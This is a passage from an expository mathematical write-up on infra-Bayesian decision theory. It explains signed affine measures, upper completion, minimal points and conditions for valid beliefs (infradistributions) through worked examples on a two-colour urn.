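| Sure 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Each worst case is 1 minus the largest regret, so maximin over these pairs picks the bet on black, as minimax regret does. Without the constants, maximin picked the sure 0.6. However, the constants now depend on the menu of offers as well as on the urn, so they no longer describe only the agent's beliefs about the balls. Hurwicz's rule does not reduce to maximin in this way, because its average of the best and worst cases need not be concave.

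### Signed affine measures

A signed affine measure, or sa-measure, is a pair (m, b) where m is a signed measure and b is at least the negative mass of m. The pair (0.5, −0.2; 0.2) is an sa-measure, but (0.5, −0.2; 0.1) is not, because the negative mass is 0.2 in both. Every a-measure is also an sa-measure, since its negative mass is 0 and its constant is nonnegative.

The condition on b is exactly what keeps the value m(f) + b from being negative for any utility function between 0 and 1. To see this, split m into its positive part and its negative part, and write N for the negative mass. The positive part contributes at least 0 to m(f), because f is never negative. The negative part takes away at most N, because f is never more than 1. So

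m(f) + b ≥ b − N,

and this is at least 0 if b is at least N.

Conversely, suppose b is smaller than N. Let f be 1 wherever the mass is negative and 0 elsewhere. Then m(f) = −N, so the value b − N is negative. For (0.5, −0.2; 0.1), this f is 1 on black and 0 on red, and the value is −0.1.

On an infinite outcome space, that f may jump between 0 and 1. The theory allows only continuous utility functions, but these can approximate f as closely as necessary. For example, let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let m spread a mass of 1 evenly over them and put a mass of −1 on the point 0.5. The constant must then be at least 1. If it were 0.99, a utility function shaped like a narrow triangle, with height 1 at 0.5 and a base 0.01 wide, would have a negative value. Its integral over the spread-out mass is 0.005, so its value would be 0.005 − 1 + 0.99 = −0.005.

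Appel and Kosoy write the condition with a different sign convention. They split m into a sum m⁺ + m⁻, where m⁻ is a negative measure, while most textbooks subtract two positive measures. Their m⁻(1) is therefore −0.2 in the examples on red and black, and their condition, b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0, is equivalent to b ≥ N. After a reader got confused, Appel agreed that the usual convention would be better, but said the proof pages were very slow to edit.

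Any bounded utility function can be shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which option has the highest expected utility. Payments between −100 and 300, for example, fit the range after adding 100 and dividing by 400. The upper limit of 1 allows a constant to offset negative mass. If f could be arbitrarily large on black, no constant could offset a mass of −0.2 there.

### Both kinds of pair form cones

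The sa-measures form a closed convex cone, meaning that sums, nonnegative multiples and limits of sa-measures are also sa-measures. This is because they are exactly the pairs whose value is at least 0 for every f between 0 and 1. For any such f, adding two pairs adds their values, multiplying a pair by a nonnegative number multiplies its value by that number, and a limit of nonnegative values is nonnegative. The a-measures form a smaller closed convex cone inside this one.

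The argument about limits relies on convergence in the weak topology, which Appel and Kosoy use. In this topology, measures m₁, m₂, … converge to m if mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every continuous f. For example, unit masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to a unit mass at 1. They do not converge under total variation distance, a common alternative that compares how much mass two measures assign to each set, because each of them is as far from the unit mass at 1 as two unit masses can be.

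They argue that the weak topology also suits an agent whose hypotheses are never exactly right. Two distributions over histories that agree for a very long time and then diverge are close in the weak topology but may be far apart in total variation. A hypothesis can therefore be close to the truth in the weak topology even if the two eventually diverge.

With two outcomes, one can picture both cones in three dimensions, with axes for the mass on red, the mass on black and the constant. The a-measures fill the corner where all three coordinates are at least 0, which is an infinite pyramid with three edges. The sa-measures fill a wider pyramid with four edges, which run from the origin through

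(1, 0; 0), (0, 1; 0), (−1, 0; 1) and (0, −1; 1).

Every sa-measure on red and black is a sum of nonnegative multiples of these four. For example, (0.5, −0.2; 0.3) is 0.6 times (1, 0; 0), plus 0.1 times (−1, 0; 1), plus 0.2 times (0, −1; 1).

The edges also show what adding an sa-measure does to a belief. Adding (1, 0; 0) puts an extra unit of mass on red. Adding (−1, 0; 1) removes a unit of mass from red and adds a guaranteed value of 1. Neither change can lower the value of any f between 0 and 1, because the first adds f(red) to that value and the second adds 1 − f(red).

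### Utility functions account for every positive functional

A functional on pairs assigns a real number to each pair. Appel and Kosoy call a functional positive if it is linear, continuous and at least 0 on every sa-measure. Each utility function f between 0 and 1 provides one, namely the functional that sends (m, b) to m(f) + b. Their Theorem 1 states that there are no others, apart from multiples. Every positive functional has the form

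(m, b) ↦ c(m(f) + b)

for some number c ≥ 0 and some continuous f with values between 0 and 1.

With two outcomes, the proof takes only a few lines. A linear functional F on triples has the form

F(r, k; b) = αr + βk + γb,

where r and k are the masses on red and black. Applying F to (1, 0; 0) gives α, so α must be at least 0. Applying it to (−1, 0; 1) gives γ − α, so α can be at most γ. The other two edges show in the same way that β lies between 0 and γ. If γ is 0, then α and β are 0 too, and F is 0 everywhere. Otherwise, let c = γ, f(red) = α/γ and f(black) = β/γ. Both utilities are between 0 and 1, and F is c times m(f) + b.

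For example, 2r + 5k + 10b is 10 times the value of a utility function that is 0.2 on red and 0.5 on black. Writing 2r + 5k + 4b this way would require a utility of 1.25 on black, and the expression is not positive, since it equals −1 at (0, −1; 1).

The general proof works the same way, but uses a unit mass δ_x at each outcome x instead of the masses on red and black. It defines f(x) as F(δ_x, 0) / F(0, 1), where each pair lists a measure and then its constant. This f is continuous because, in the weak topology, δ_y converges to δ_x as y converges to x.

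Convex analysis distinguishes two sets of pairs by finding a linear functional with a lower infimum on one set than on the other. When that functional is positive, Theorem 1 turns it into a utility function with different lower expectations under the two sets, so an agent with that utility function would have a reason to care which set it believed. Appel and Kosoy describe the theorem as fairly elementary and expect that someone has already proved a more general version.

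### Why admit negative mass at all?

The theory requires the pairs that determine a belief's lower expectations to be a-measures. A reader of the 2020 post asked why the theory then uses signed measures. Appel replied that adding an sa-measure to an a-measure can produce a better a-measure that adding another a-measure could not produce.

Starting from P, the calculation is

(0.5, 0.5; 0) + (−0.3, 0; 0.3) = (0.2, 0.5; 0.3).

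The added pair is an sa-measure, because its negative mass and its constant are both 0.3. The result has no negative mass, so it is an a-measure. Its value exceeds that of P by

0.3 − 0.3 f(red) = 0.3 (1 − f(red)),

which is never negative while f(red) is at most 1.

| Utility on red and black | (0.5, 0.5; 0) | (0.2, 0.5; 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
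| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

No a-measure could have produced this result. Adding an a-measure never reduces the mass on any outcome, and the mass on red has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

The new pair describes an ordinary betting rule. Someone draws from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, but cancels 60% of the red draws at random and pays the bettor 1 for each cancelled draw, whatever the bet was. Red then counts with probability 0.2, black with probability 0.5, and the cancelled draws add 0.3 to the value of every bet. A bettor whose utility function lies between 0 and 1 can never lose from this rule.

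The pair matters because the theory is meant to give each belief a single standard form. The set that contains only P gives the same lower expectation for every f between 0 and 1 as the set that contains P, the new pair and the segment between them, because P always has the lowest value. The two sets should therefore count as the same belief and have the same standard form. Appel and Kosoy get this form by upper completion, which adds every sa-measure to every point of a set and produces the same result from both. Adding only a-measures would leave the two sets different, because only one would contain the new pair.

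Appel acknowledged that one could complete a set with sa-measures and then discard every pair that still has negative mass. The post that applies the theory to policies does this. Discarding those pairs preserves all lower expectations for utilities with values between 0 and 1, but loses a clean connection with convex analysis, where the Legendre–Fenchel duality theorem lets one convert a set into its lower expectation function and back.

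The difference appears for functions outside the permitted range. Let f be 2 on red and 0 on black. P gives f the value 1, and each addition of (−1, 0; 1) lowers the value by 1, so the infimum over the completed set is −∞. Among the a-measures alone, the lowest value is 0.5, because the mass on red cannot go below 0. The value −∞ marks f as outside the range, and the duality result in the 2020 theory uses this value for every function that takes values outside [0, 1].

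Appel and Kosoy compare negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. The comparison fits here because the sa-measure (−0.3, 0; 0.3) only connects two ordinary a-measures, and an agent never needs it to evaluate options. Aryal and colleagues define their finite version without signed measures and calculate lower expectations from a-measures alone.

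### Adding only a-measures

One could also complete a set by adding only a-measures. This cannot lower the value of any function f that is nonnegative everywhere, however large f gets. Appel therefore described this alternative as the right one for utilities that are at least 0 and have no upper limit.

The calculation with P shows why the two choices go together. If f is 2 on red and 0 on black, P is worth 1, but (0.2, 0.5; 0.3) is worth only 0.7, because it trades red, now worth 2, for a guaranteed 1. Once such utilities are possible, the two pairs describe different beliefs, and a standard form should distinguish them.

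Theorem 1 also becomes more complicated. The functional that returns only the mass on red is linear, continuous and at least 0 on every a-measure, but it is not a multiple of m(f) + b for any f, because it ignores b. It is only a limit of such multiples. If f is n on red and 0 on black, dividing m(f) + b by n gives the mass on red plus b/n, and b/n goes to 0 as n grows.

Appel's main objection concerned normalization, which rescales a belief so that E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the constant functions 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible utility functions, so fixing their values is natural. Without an upper limit, 1 is no longer the best, and Appel saw no reason to set E(1) = 1 rather than E(10) = 10.

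This choice makes no difference for a single measure with a constant of 0, since the value of a constant c is λc and both rules set λ to 1, but it does for sets of pairs. In the set containing P and Q, the value of c is c under P and 0.7c + 0.3 under Q. The lower expectation of 1 is 1, so the set is normalized in the usual way, but the lower expectation of 10 is 7.3. Multiplying both pairs by about 1.37 would raise that to 10, but would also raise the lower expectation of 1 to about 1.37.

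He and Kosoy had a candidate for a different normalization, but he remembered becoming convinced that it failed for belief functions, which assign a set of pairs to each policy. He also said the version with sa-measures seemed to work better for a logic they were developing. He said they had changed their minds "like 3 times" about which pairs to add, because they kept running into new problems where the other choice worked better.

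They changed course again in a follow-up post, which allows any bounded continuous f, including functions with negative values. Adding mass to red then lowers the value of a bet that loses money on red. Increasing the constant is the only addition that never lowers any value, so the follow-up theory completes sets that way and uses a-measures throughout.

| Permitted utilities | Additions that never lower a value | Adding (−0.3, 0; 0.3) | Adding (0.1, 0; 0) |
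|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | any sa-measure | never lowers it | never lowers it |
| 0 upwards, no limit | any a-measure | lowers it if f(red) > 1 | never lowers it |
| any bounded function | a larger constant only | lowers it if f(red) > 1 | lowers it if f(red) < 0 |

Appel wrote that he made this change only after a month of trying to get good behaviour from the version with utilities between 0 and 1. The wider range gave better results for combining beliefs and for measuring distances between them. The follow-up post keeps the normalization E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, although by its own account fixing the value of 1 is now more arbitrary. It also lists as a drawback that agents whose utilities do lie between 0 and 1 now have beliefs containing information they have no use for. Such an agent would make the same choices under P alone as under P together with (0.2, 0.5; 0.3), but these are two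 different beliefs in the follow-up theory.

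## Completing a set and finding its minimal points

The standard form of a belief contains every pair that one can add without changing any lower expectation. This set is infinite, but its minimal points, usually far fewer, determine it.

Four pairs on red and black will serve as examples:

A = (0.5, 0.5; 0), B = (0.2, 0.5; 0.3), C = (0.9, 0.1; 0), D = (0.7, 0.3; 0.05).

A is the pair P from the previous section, and B is the betting rule that cancels 60% of the red draws. C is an urn with 90% red balls, and D is an urn with 70% red balls plus a guaranteed bonus of 0.05.

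| Utility on red and black | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

A has the lowest value whenever red is worth at least as much as black, and C has the lowest value whenever black is worth at least as much as red. The set containing only A and C therefore has the same lower expectations as the set containing all four.

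### Convex hull, closure and upper completion

The first step is to take the convex hull, which adds all mixtures of the pairs in the set. For example, the midpoint of A and C is (0.7, 0.3; 0). As with credal sets, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of the pairs in it, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

The next step is to close the set by adding its limit points. This also leaves every lower expectation unchanged, because the value at a limit point is the limit of the values at the points that converge to it.

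Closing should come after taking the convex hull, since the hull of a closed set is not always closed. For example, the set containing (0, 0; 0) and (n, 0; 1) for every positive integer n is closed, because its points are too far apart to converge to anything new. A mixture with weight 1/n on (n, 0; 1) and the rest on (0, 0; 0) equals (1, 0; 1/n). As n grows, these mixtures converge to (1, 0; 0), which is not a mixture of pairs in the set. Closing a convex set always leaves it convex.

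The last step is upper completion, which adds every sa-measure to every point of the set. This cannot lower any expectation, because no sa-measure has a negative value. The upper completion of A alone is a copy of the four-edged pyramid of sa-measures, moved so that its tip is at A. The upper completion of the segment from A to C is everything the pyramid passes through as its tip slides along the segment.

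Upper completion preserves convexity, and Appel and Kosoy prove that it also preserves closure. This needs a proof because the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. In the plane, the points with x > 0 and y ≥ 1/x form a closed set, and so does the horizontal axis. Adding every point of one to every point of the other gives all the points above the axis but none on it. This happens because two sequences of points can diverge in opposite directions while their sums converge. This cannot happen with sa-measures. If the sums converge, their constants are bounded, and both constants in each sum are nonnegative, so each is bounded as well. The constants bound the negative masses, so the positive masses must also be bounded, since large ones could not cancel. Both sequences are therefore bounded and have convergent subsequences, whose limits add up to the limit of the sums.

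### Why there is nothing more to add

Upper completion adds a pair only if a single member of the set is worth no more than that pair for every utility function f. A looser rule would add a pair whenever each f has some member worth no more than the pair, even if the member varies with f. Neither rule can change a lower expectation.

D shows how the two rules might differ. For each f, at least one of A and C is worth less than D. But D is worth less than A when black pays 1 and red pays 0, and less than C when red pays 1 and black pays 0, so no sa-measure added to A or C alone gives D. D is instead the sum of (0, 0; 0.05) and the midpoint of A and C.

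Appel and Kosoy state in Proposition 2 that the upper completion of any nonempty, closed, convex set contains exactly the pairs that one can add without lowering E(f) for any f between 0 and 1. This can fail if the set is not convex, as it does for D when the set contains only A and C, without the segment between them.

For that segment, four inequalities describe the whole upper completion. A pair (r, k; b) belongs to it exactly when

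b ≥ 0, r + b ≥ 0.5, k + b ≥ 0.1 and r + k + b ≥ 1.

The left-hand sides are the new pair's values when the utilities of red and black are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The right-hand sides are the corresponding lower expectations. These four utility functions are the corners of the square of all utility functions. The diagonal where red and black have equal utility divides the square into two triangles. The lower expectation equals the value of A on one triangle and the value of C on the other, so it is linear on each. The gap between the new pair's value and the lower expectation is therefore also linear on each triangle, and it is smallest at a corner.

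D passes all four tests, with values of 0.05, 0.75, 0.35 and 1.05. The pair Q = (0.1, 0.6; 0.3) from the previous section fails the second test because r + b is only 0.4. Adding Q would reduce the lower expectation of a full bet on red from 0.5 to 0.4.

The general proof finds such a utility function for any pair M outside the upper completion. Since the upper completion is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear functional F whose value at M is strictly below its infimum over the upper completion. With two outcomes, this means that a plane separates M from the set. For Q, the plane r + b = 0.45 works.

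F cannot be negative on any sa-measure N. If it were, adding larger and larger multiples of N to any point of the upper completion would give points that are still in the upper completion, and F would decrease on them without limit, eventually below its value at M. So F is a positive functional, and by Theorem 1 it is a positive multiple of m(f) + b for some utility function f. For this f, the value of M is less than E(f), so adding M would change the belief.

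It also follows that one completed set contains another exactly when its lower expectation is no higher for any f. Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, rank strategies by a similar comparison of sets. In one of their games, a player loses amounts of two assets. Depending on the opponent's column, the player loses (0, 0) or (4, 4) in the first row and (3, 1) or (1, 3) in the second. Neither row is better in both columns. Hamel and Löhne take all mixtures of a row's losses and add every loss that is no larger than one of these mixtures in either asset, much as economists assume that people can dispose of goods freely. The first row's set then contains every loss up to (4, 4). The second row's set is smaller and lies inside it, so the second row gives better protection against the worst case. The loss of (0, 0) has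 no effect on the comparison, just as B has no effect on the lower expectations of a set that contains A.

### Minimal points and a test for finding them

A pair M lies above a pair M′ if M equals M′ plus an sa-measure. A minimal point of a set is a point that lies above no other point of the set. Upper completion cannot add a minimal point, so any minimal point of the completed set must have been in the original set.

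Weidner (2016), in *Scalarization in vector optimization by functions with uniform sublevel sets*, gives a more general definition. An element of a set A is efficient with respect to a set D if subtracting a member of D from it never gives a different element of A. Minimal points are the efficient points when D is the cone of sa-measures. An order defined this way depends only on the difference between two points, which is not true of every preference. As Weidner points out, someone may prefer two spoonfuls of sugar in their coffee to one, but not four to three.

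Weidner also shows that such a relation is a partial order compatible with scaling exactly when D is a convex cone that never contains both a nonzero point and its negative. The sa-measures meet this condition. If N and −N are both sa-measures, their constants can't be negative, so both are 0. Their measures then can't have any negative mass, so N is zero. This means two different pairs can't each lie above the other.

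The definition of an sa-measure leads directly to a test. M = (m, b) lies above M′ = (m′, b′) exactly when

b − b′ ≥ the negative mass of m − m′.

With finitely many outcomes, the right-hand side is the sum of m′(x) − m(x) over the outcomes x where m has less mass than m′.

| Is this pair | above this one? | Shortfall in mass | Extra constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
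| B | C | 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| B | D | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| A | C | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| C | A | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| D | A | 0.2 | 0.05 | no |
| D | C | 0.2 | 0.05 | no |

The other five comparisons fail because a pair cannot lie above one with a larger constant. This leaves A and C as the minimal points.

If two different probability distributions both have a constant of 0, neither lies above the other. Their totals are equal, so each has less mass than the other somewhere, and neither has a larger constant to offset this. Every point of a credal set is therefore minimal.

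The test also works on infinite outcome spaces, though it ignores how close two outcomes are. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, M′ is a unit mass at 0.5 with a constant of 0, and M is a unit mass at 0.51. The negative mass of the difference is 1, so M needs a constant of at least 1 to lie above M′. This is because a continuous utility function can fall from 1 at 0.5 to 0 at 0.51.

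### Testing against mixtures

According to the table, D does not lie above any of the other three pairs, so it is a minimal point of the set of four pairs. It is not a minimal point of their convex hull, because it lies above the midpoint of A and C. Its value exceeds the lower expectation by at least 0.05 for every f. Comparing the pairs only with each other would not reveal that D is unnecessary.

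Testing each pair against all mixtures of the others avoids this. If w is the weight on C in a mixture of A and C, the mixture is (0.5 + 0.4w, 0.5 − 0.4w; 0), and the shortfall of D against it is |0.2 − 0.4w|. D's extra constant of 0.05 is at least as large as this shortfall when w is between 0.375 and 0.625, so D lies above all of those mixtures.

With more pairs, this becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the objective and constraints are all linear. Let (m, b) be the pair to test and (m₁, b₁), …, (mₙ, bₙ) the other pairs. The unknowns are nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1 and a nonnegative number sₓ for each outcome x, which stands for the shortfall there. The program minimizes

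Σₓ sₓ + Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ − b

subject to sₓ ≥ Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ(x) − m(x) for every x.

The pair lies above some mixture of the others exactly when the minimum is 0 or less. The minimum is −0.05 for D, with equal weights on A and C, and 0 for B, with all the weight on A.

The test still finds every redundant pair when the mixtures exclude the pair being tested. For example, if M equals ½M + ½N plus an sa-measure, then M equals N plus twice that sa-measure, so M already lies above N. A pair that lies above a mixture of the others can be dropped without changing the upper completion of the convex hull. Pairs should be dropped one at a time, with the rest tested against those that remain. Otherwise, if a list contained the same pair twice, both copies would be dropped.

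### Every point lies above a minimal one

A set without minimal points would be a problem for a standard form based on them. The pairs (0.5, 0.5; 1), (0.5, 0.5; 1/2), (0.5, 0.5; 1/3) and so on form such a set, because each lies above the next. This set is not closed, and its closure has the minimal point A. Theorem 2 states that every nonempty closed set of sa-measures, convex or not, has minimal points, and that each point of the set is either minimal or lies above a minimal point.

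This is because the pairs below any given pair have bounded constants and masses. Suppose M has constant b and positive mass p, the total size of the positive part of its measure. A pair below M must have a constant between 0 and b, so its negative mass is at most b. Its positive mass is at most p + b, since moving down can add mass only by reducing the constant by at least as much. For example, B has positive mass 0.7 and constant 0.3, so no pair below it can have a positive mass greater than 1, which is the mass of A. The points of a closed set that lie below M, together with M itself, therefore form a compact set, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

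Appel and Kosoy finish the proof with Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. A chain is a collection of points in which, of any two, one lies above the other. Because of compactness, the set contains, for each chain, a point below or equal to all of the chain's members. Zorn's lemma then guarantees a minimal point. Appel and Kosoy suspected that the proof could avoid the full axiom of choice.

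A shorter argument avoids Zorn's lemma. Let f be 1/2 on every outcome. Every nonzero sa-measure has a strictly positive value under f, because its negative part subtracts at most half of its constant. By compactness, some point has the lowest value under f among the points of the set that are below or equal to M. This point is minimal, because any other point of the set below it would also be below M and have a strictly lower value. Going from B down to A reduces the value from 0.65 to 0.5.

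### What the minimal points determine

For a nonempty closed set, the infimum over the minimal points equals the infimum over the whole set (Proposition 3). This follows immediately because every other point lies above a minimal one, whose value under any f is no greater.

The minimal points of the convex hull of A, B, C and D are exactly the points on the segment from A to C. In any mixture that includes B or D, replacing B by A and D by the midpoint of A and C gives a lower point. Every point on the segment is a probability distribution with a constant of 0, so none lies above another.

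By Proposition 4, upper completion of a nonempty, closed, convex set leaves its minimal points unchanged, and completing the minimal points alone gives the same result as completing the whole set. The first part holds because each new point lies above an old one. The second holds because any point of the upper completion is an original point plus an sa-measure, and that original point is a minimal point plus an sa-measure or zero. Since the sum of two sa-measures is an sa-measure, every point of the completion is a minimal point plus a single sa-measure. Completing the segment from A to C therefore gives the same set as completing the hull of all four pairs.

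By Theorem 3, if two nonempty, closed, convex sets have different minimal points, then some utility function has different lower expectations under them. For the proof, suppose the upper completion of each set contained all the minimal points of the other. Each upper completion would then contain the other, so they would be equal, and by Proposition 4 the original sets would have the same minimal points. One of the sets must therefore have a minimal point M outside the upper completion of the other.

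We can separate M from that upper completion, as in the proof of Proposition 2, to get a utility function f under which the value of M is less than the other set's lower expectation. The set containing M has a lower expectation of at most that value, so the two lower expectations differ. For example, Q is a minimal point of the segment from A to Q but is outside the upper completion of the segment from A to C. A full bet on red has a lower expectation of 0.4 under the first segment and 0.5 under the second.

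Convexity is again essential. The sets {A, C} and {A, C, D} have the same lower expectations but different minimal points, because D is minimal in the second. For closed convex sets, Proposition 3 and Theorem 3 together imply that two sets have the same minimal points exactly when they have the same lower expectations. The upper completion is then a standard form, because two different closed, convex, upper-complete sets always differ in some lower expectation. Appel and Kosoy expected that someone had already proved Theorems 2 and 3 in greater generality, and they expected the same of Theorem 1.

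Minimal points are easier to find in the follow-up theory, which completes sets only by increasing the constant. In that theory, a point is minimal if lowering its constant by any amount would take it out of the set. In the hull of the four pairs, D is still not minimal, because the midpoint of A and C has the same measure and a smaller constant. B is minimal, because no other point of the hull has its measure.

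### Extreme minimal points

An extreme point of a convex set is not a mixture of other points in the set. A triangle's extreme points are its corners. Every point on the segment from A to C is minimal, but only A and C are extreme. The midpoint (0.7, 0.3; 0) is minimal because it lies above no other point, but its value is always the average of the values of A and C, so lower expectations can be calculated without it. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues therefore stores only extreme minimal points.

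For a finite list without duplicates, the linear program finds these points. A pair that does not lie above any mixture of the others is an extreme minimal point of the list's convex hull. A pair that does lie above a mixture can be minimal only if it equals that mixture. The midpoint of A and C and the pair B both give a minimum of 0 when tested against A and C, but only the midpoint is minimal.

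A mixture of two minimal points is not always minimal. Consider A, C and (0.6, 0.2; 0), which describes a draw that is cancelled without payment a fifth of the time. A has less red mass than this new pair, and C has less black mass, so neither lies above it. The midpoint of A and C does lie above it, because it has 0.1 more mass on each colour. In the convex hull of these three pairs, the minimal points form two segments, one from A to the new pair and one from the new pair to C. Their union is not convex, so taking the convex hull of a set's minimal points can bring back points that are not minimal.

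A set can also have infinitely many extreme minimal points, even with only three outcomes. The probability distributions on three outcomes form a triangle, and any disc inside it is a credal set. Every point of the disc is minimal, and the points on its edge are also extreme.

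## Conditions for a valid belief, and how to normalize it

A closed, convex, upper-complete set can still be useless as a belief. For example, the upper completion of the single sa-measure (0.5, −0.2; 0.2) assigns a lower expectation of 0.2 to a bet that pays nothing and 0 to a bet that pays 1 on black, so an agent with this belief would turn down the second bet even if it were free.

Appel and Kosoy exclude such sets with a list of conditions. They call a set an infradistribution if it meets all of them, and an inframeasure if it meets all of them except normalization.

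| Condition on the set | What can go wrong without it | What it means for the lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty | there are no values to compare | E(f) is a finite number for every f between 0 and 1 |
| Closed | sets that differ only in limit points count as different beliefs | no effect |
| Convex | sets that differ only in mixtures count as different beliefs | no effect, since E is concave anyway |
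| Upper-complete | sets that differ only in redundant pairs count as different beliefs | E(f) = −∞ if f leaves the range from 0 to 1 |
| No negative mass in minimal points | a better payoff can have a lower value | E never falls when f rises |
| Bounded or weakly bounded scale | a tiny change in f can change E(f) completely | E is Lipschitz, or at least uniformly continuous |
| Normalized | prior weights lose their meaning | E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 |

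Closure, convexity and upper completeness do not restrict the lower expectations, as the previous section showed, but the conditions below them in the table do. An infradistribution and its lower expectation function E determine each other, because the infradistribution contains exactly the pairs (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least E(f) for every function f between 0 and 1.

The completed convex hull of a finite list of a-measures meets every condition except perhaps normalization, which requires the smallest constant b to be 0 and the smallest λ + b to be 1.

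### Minimal points without negative mass

This condition applies only to minimal points, because upper completion always brings in other pairs with negative mass, which do no harm.

If every minimal point is an a-measure, raising f on some outcome cannot lower the value of any minimal point. The minimal points determine the lower expectation, so E(f) cannot fall either.

The converse also holds. Suppose that E never falls when f rises, and that the completed set contains (0.5, −0.2; 0.3). This pair gives f the value

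0.5 f(red) − 0.2 f(black) + 0.3.

If we raise the utility of black to 1 and leave red alone, the pair's value becomes 0.5 f(red) + 0.1. This is at least the lower expectation of the raised function, and therefore at least E(f). It is also the value of the a-measure (0.5, 0; 0.1) under the original f. That a-measure's value is thus at least E(f) for every f, so by Proposition 2 it is in the completed set. Adding the sa-measure (0, −0.2; 0.2) to it gives the pair (0.5, −0.2; 0.3), so the pair is not minimal. The same argument works for any pair with negative mass if we raise the utility to 1 wherever the mass is negative, or approximate this with a continuous function.

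### Bounded scale

A set has bounded scale if no minimal point has a scale λ greater than some fixed number L. Suppose two utility functions differ by at most d on every outcome. Each minimal point then gives them values that differ by at most λd ≤ Ld, so their lower expectations differ by at most Ld. This means the lower expectation is a Lipschitz function of the utility function, with constant L. In a credal set every λ is 1, so an agent that knows its utilities to within 0.01 also knows its lower expectations to within 0.01.

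Conversely, a Lipschitz lower expectation implies bounded scale. The proof is simple with only one outcome, because f is then a single number between 0 and 1, and a pair is a straight line with slope λ and intercept b. Suppose E changes by at most L times the change in f, and a minimal line has a slope greater than L. The line cannot go below E, but it must touch the graph of E somewhere, or one could lower its intercept. It cannot touch at a point above f = 0, because it would fall below E just to the left of that point. So it touches at f = 0. But a line with slope L from the same starting point also stays on or above E, and it lies below the steeper line, so the steeper line is not minimal. Appel and Kosoy's general proof follows the same plan but uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to construct the less steep pair.

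A bound L on the scales also bounds the constants. If one minimal point has constant b, no other minimal point can have a constant of b + L or more, because the extra L would cover any shortfall in mass and place that point above the first, so it would not be minimal. The minimal points therefore lie in a compact set, and for each utility function some pair in the belief attains the infimum. Many proofs in the 2020 theory depend on this compactness, but Appel and Kosoy describe the bound as convenient, not essential.

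### A belief with unbounded scale

The weaker condition requires only that E be uniformly continuous. For any tolerance ε, there must be a δ such that changing f by less than δ everywhere changes E(f) by less than ε. Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this condition allows δ to shrink much faster than ε.

A belief about a single outcome shows the difference. For every t greater than 0 and at most 1, let the set contain the pair

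(1/(2√t); √t/2),

with the mass before the semicolon and the constant after it. The value of this pair exceeds √f by

f/(2√t) + √t/2 − √f = (√f − √t)² / (2√t).

This is never negative, and it is 0 when f = t. The pairs are therefore the tangent lines to the curve √f, and the lower expectation is E(f) = √f.

| t | Scale λ | Constant b | λ + b | Value at f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.505 |
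| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.005 | 50.005 | 0.505 |

The scales grow without bound as t approaches 0. All these pairs are minimal, because at f = t the pair for t has the value √t and every mixture of the others has a higher value. Dropping the pairs with large scales would change the belief. If only the pairs with scale at most 5 were kept, E(0) would be 0.05 instead of 0.

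No Lipschitz constant works for √f. Between f = 0 and f = 0.0001, the lower expectation rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in f, and this ratio grows without limit as the second value approaches 0. But the square roots of two numbers never differ by more than the square root of their difference, so keeping the change in f below 0.0001 keeps the change in E(f) below 0.01. The set therefore meets the weaker condition and is an infradistribution, though not a bounded one.

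Such beliefs can arise from ordinary ones. An infra-Bayesian agent's prior may cover infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, contains the pairs (4ⁱ; 0) and (0; 1), along with their mixtures and everything above them. Its lower expectation is the smaller of 4ⁱf and 1, and its largest scale is 4ⁱ. Let its prior weight be 1/2ⁱ. At f = 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the averaged lower expectation is

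3√f − 2f,

which gives 1, 0.625 and about 0.344. These values are 4, 10 and 22 times f, and the ratio keeps growing. Every hypothesis has bounded scale, but the mixture does not. To keep a mixture bounded, Appel and Kosoy require a finite total when each hypothesis's bound is multiplied by its prior weight. Here the products are 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mixture is uniformly continuous even so, and they prove that this is true of every mixture of infradistributions.

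Limits are another reason to accept the weaker condition. One can measure the distance between two beliefs by the largest difference between their lower expectations for any f. The smaller of nf and √f is a Lipschitz lower expectation with constant n, and it is never more than 1/(4n) below √f, so these bounded beliefs converge to the unbounded belief given by √f as n grows. A theory that admitted only bounded beliefs would therefore exclude some limits of its own beliefs. Uniform continuity avoids this problem because a limit of uniformly continuous functions in this distance is always uniformly continuous.

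### What the weaker condition excludes

With finitely many outcomes, the weaker condition follows from the others. The utility functions then form a cube, and a concave function on a cube is continuous if it is an infimum of continuous functions. Any continuous function on a cube is also uniformly continuous.

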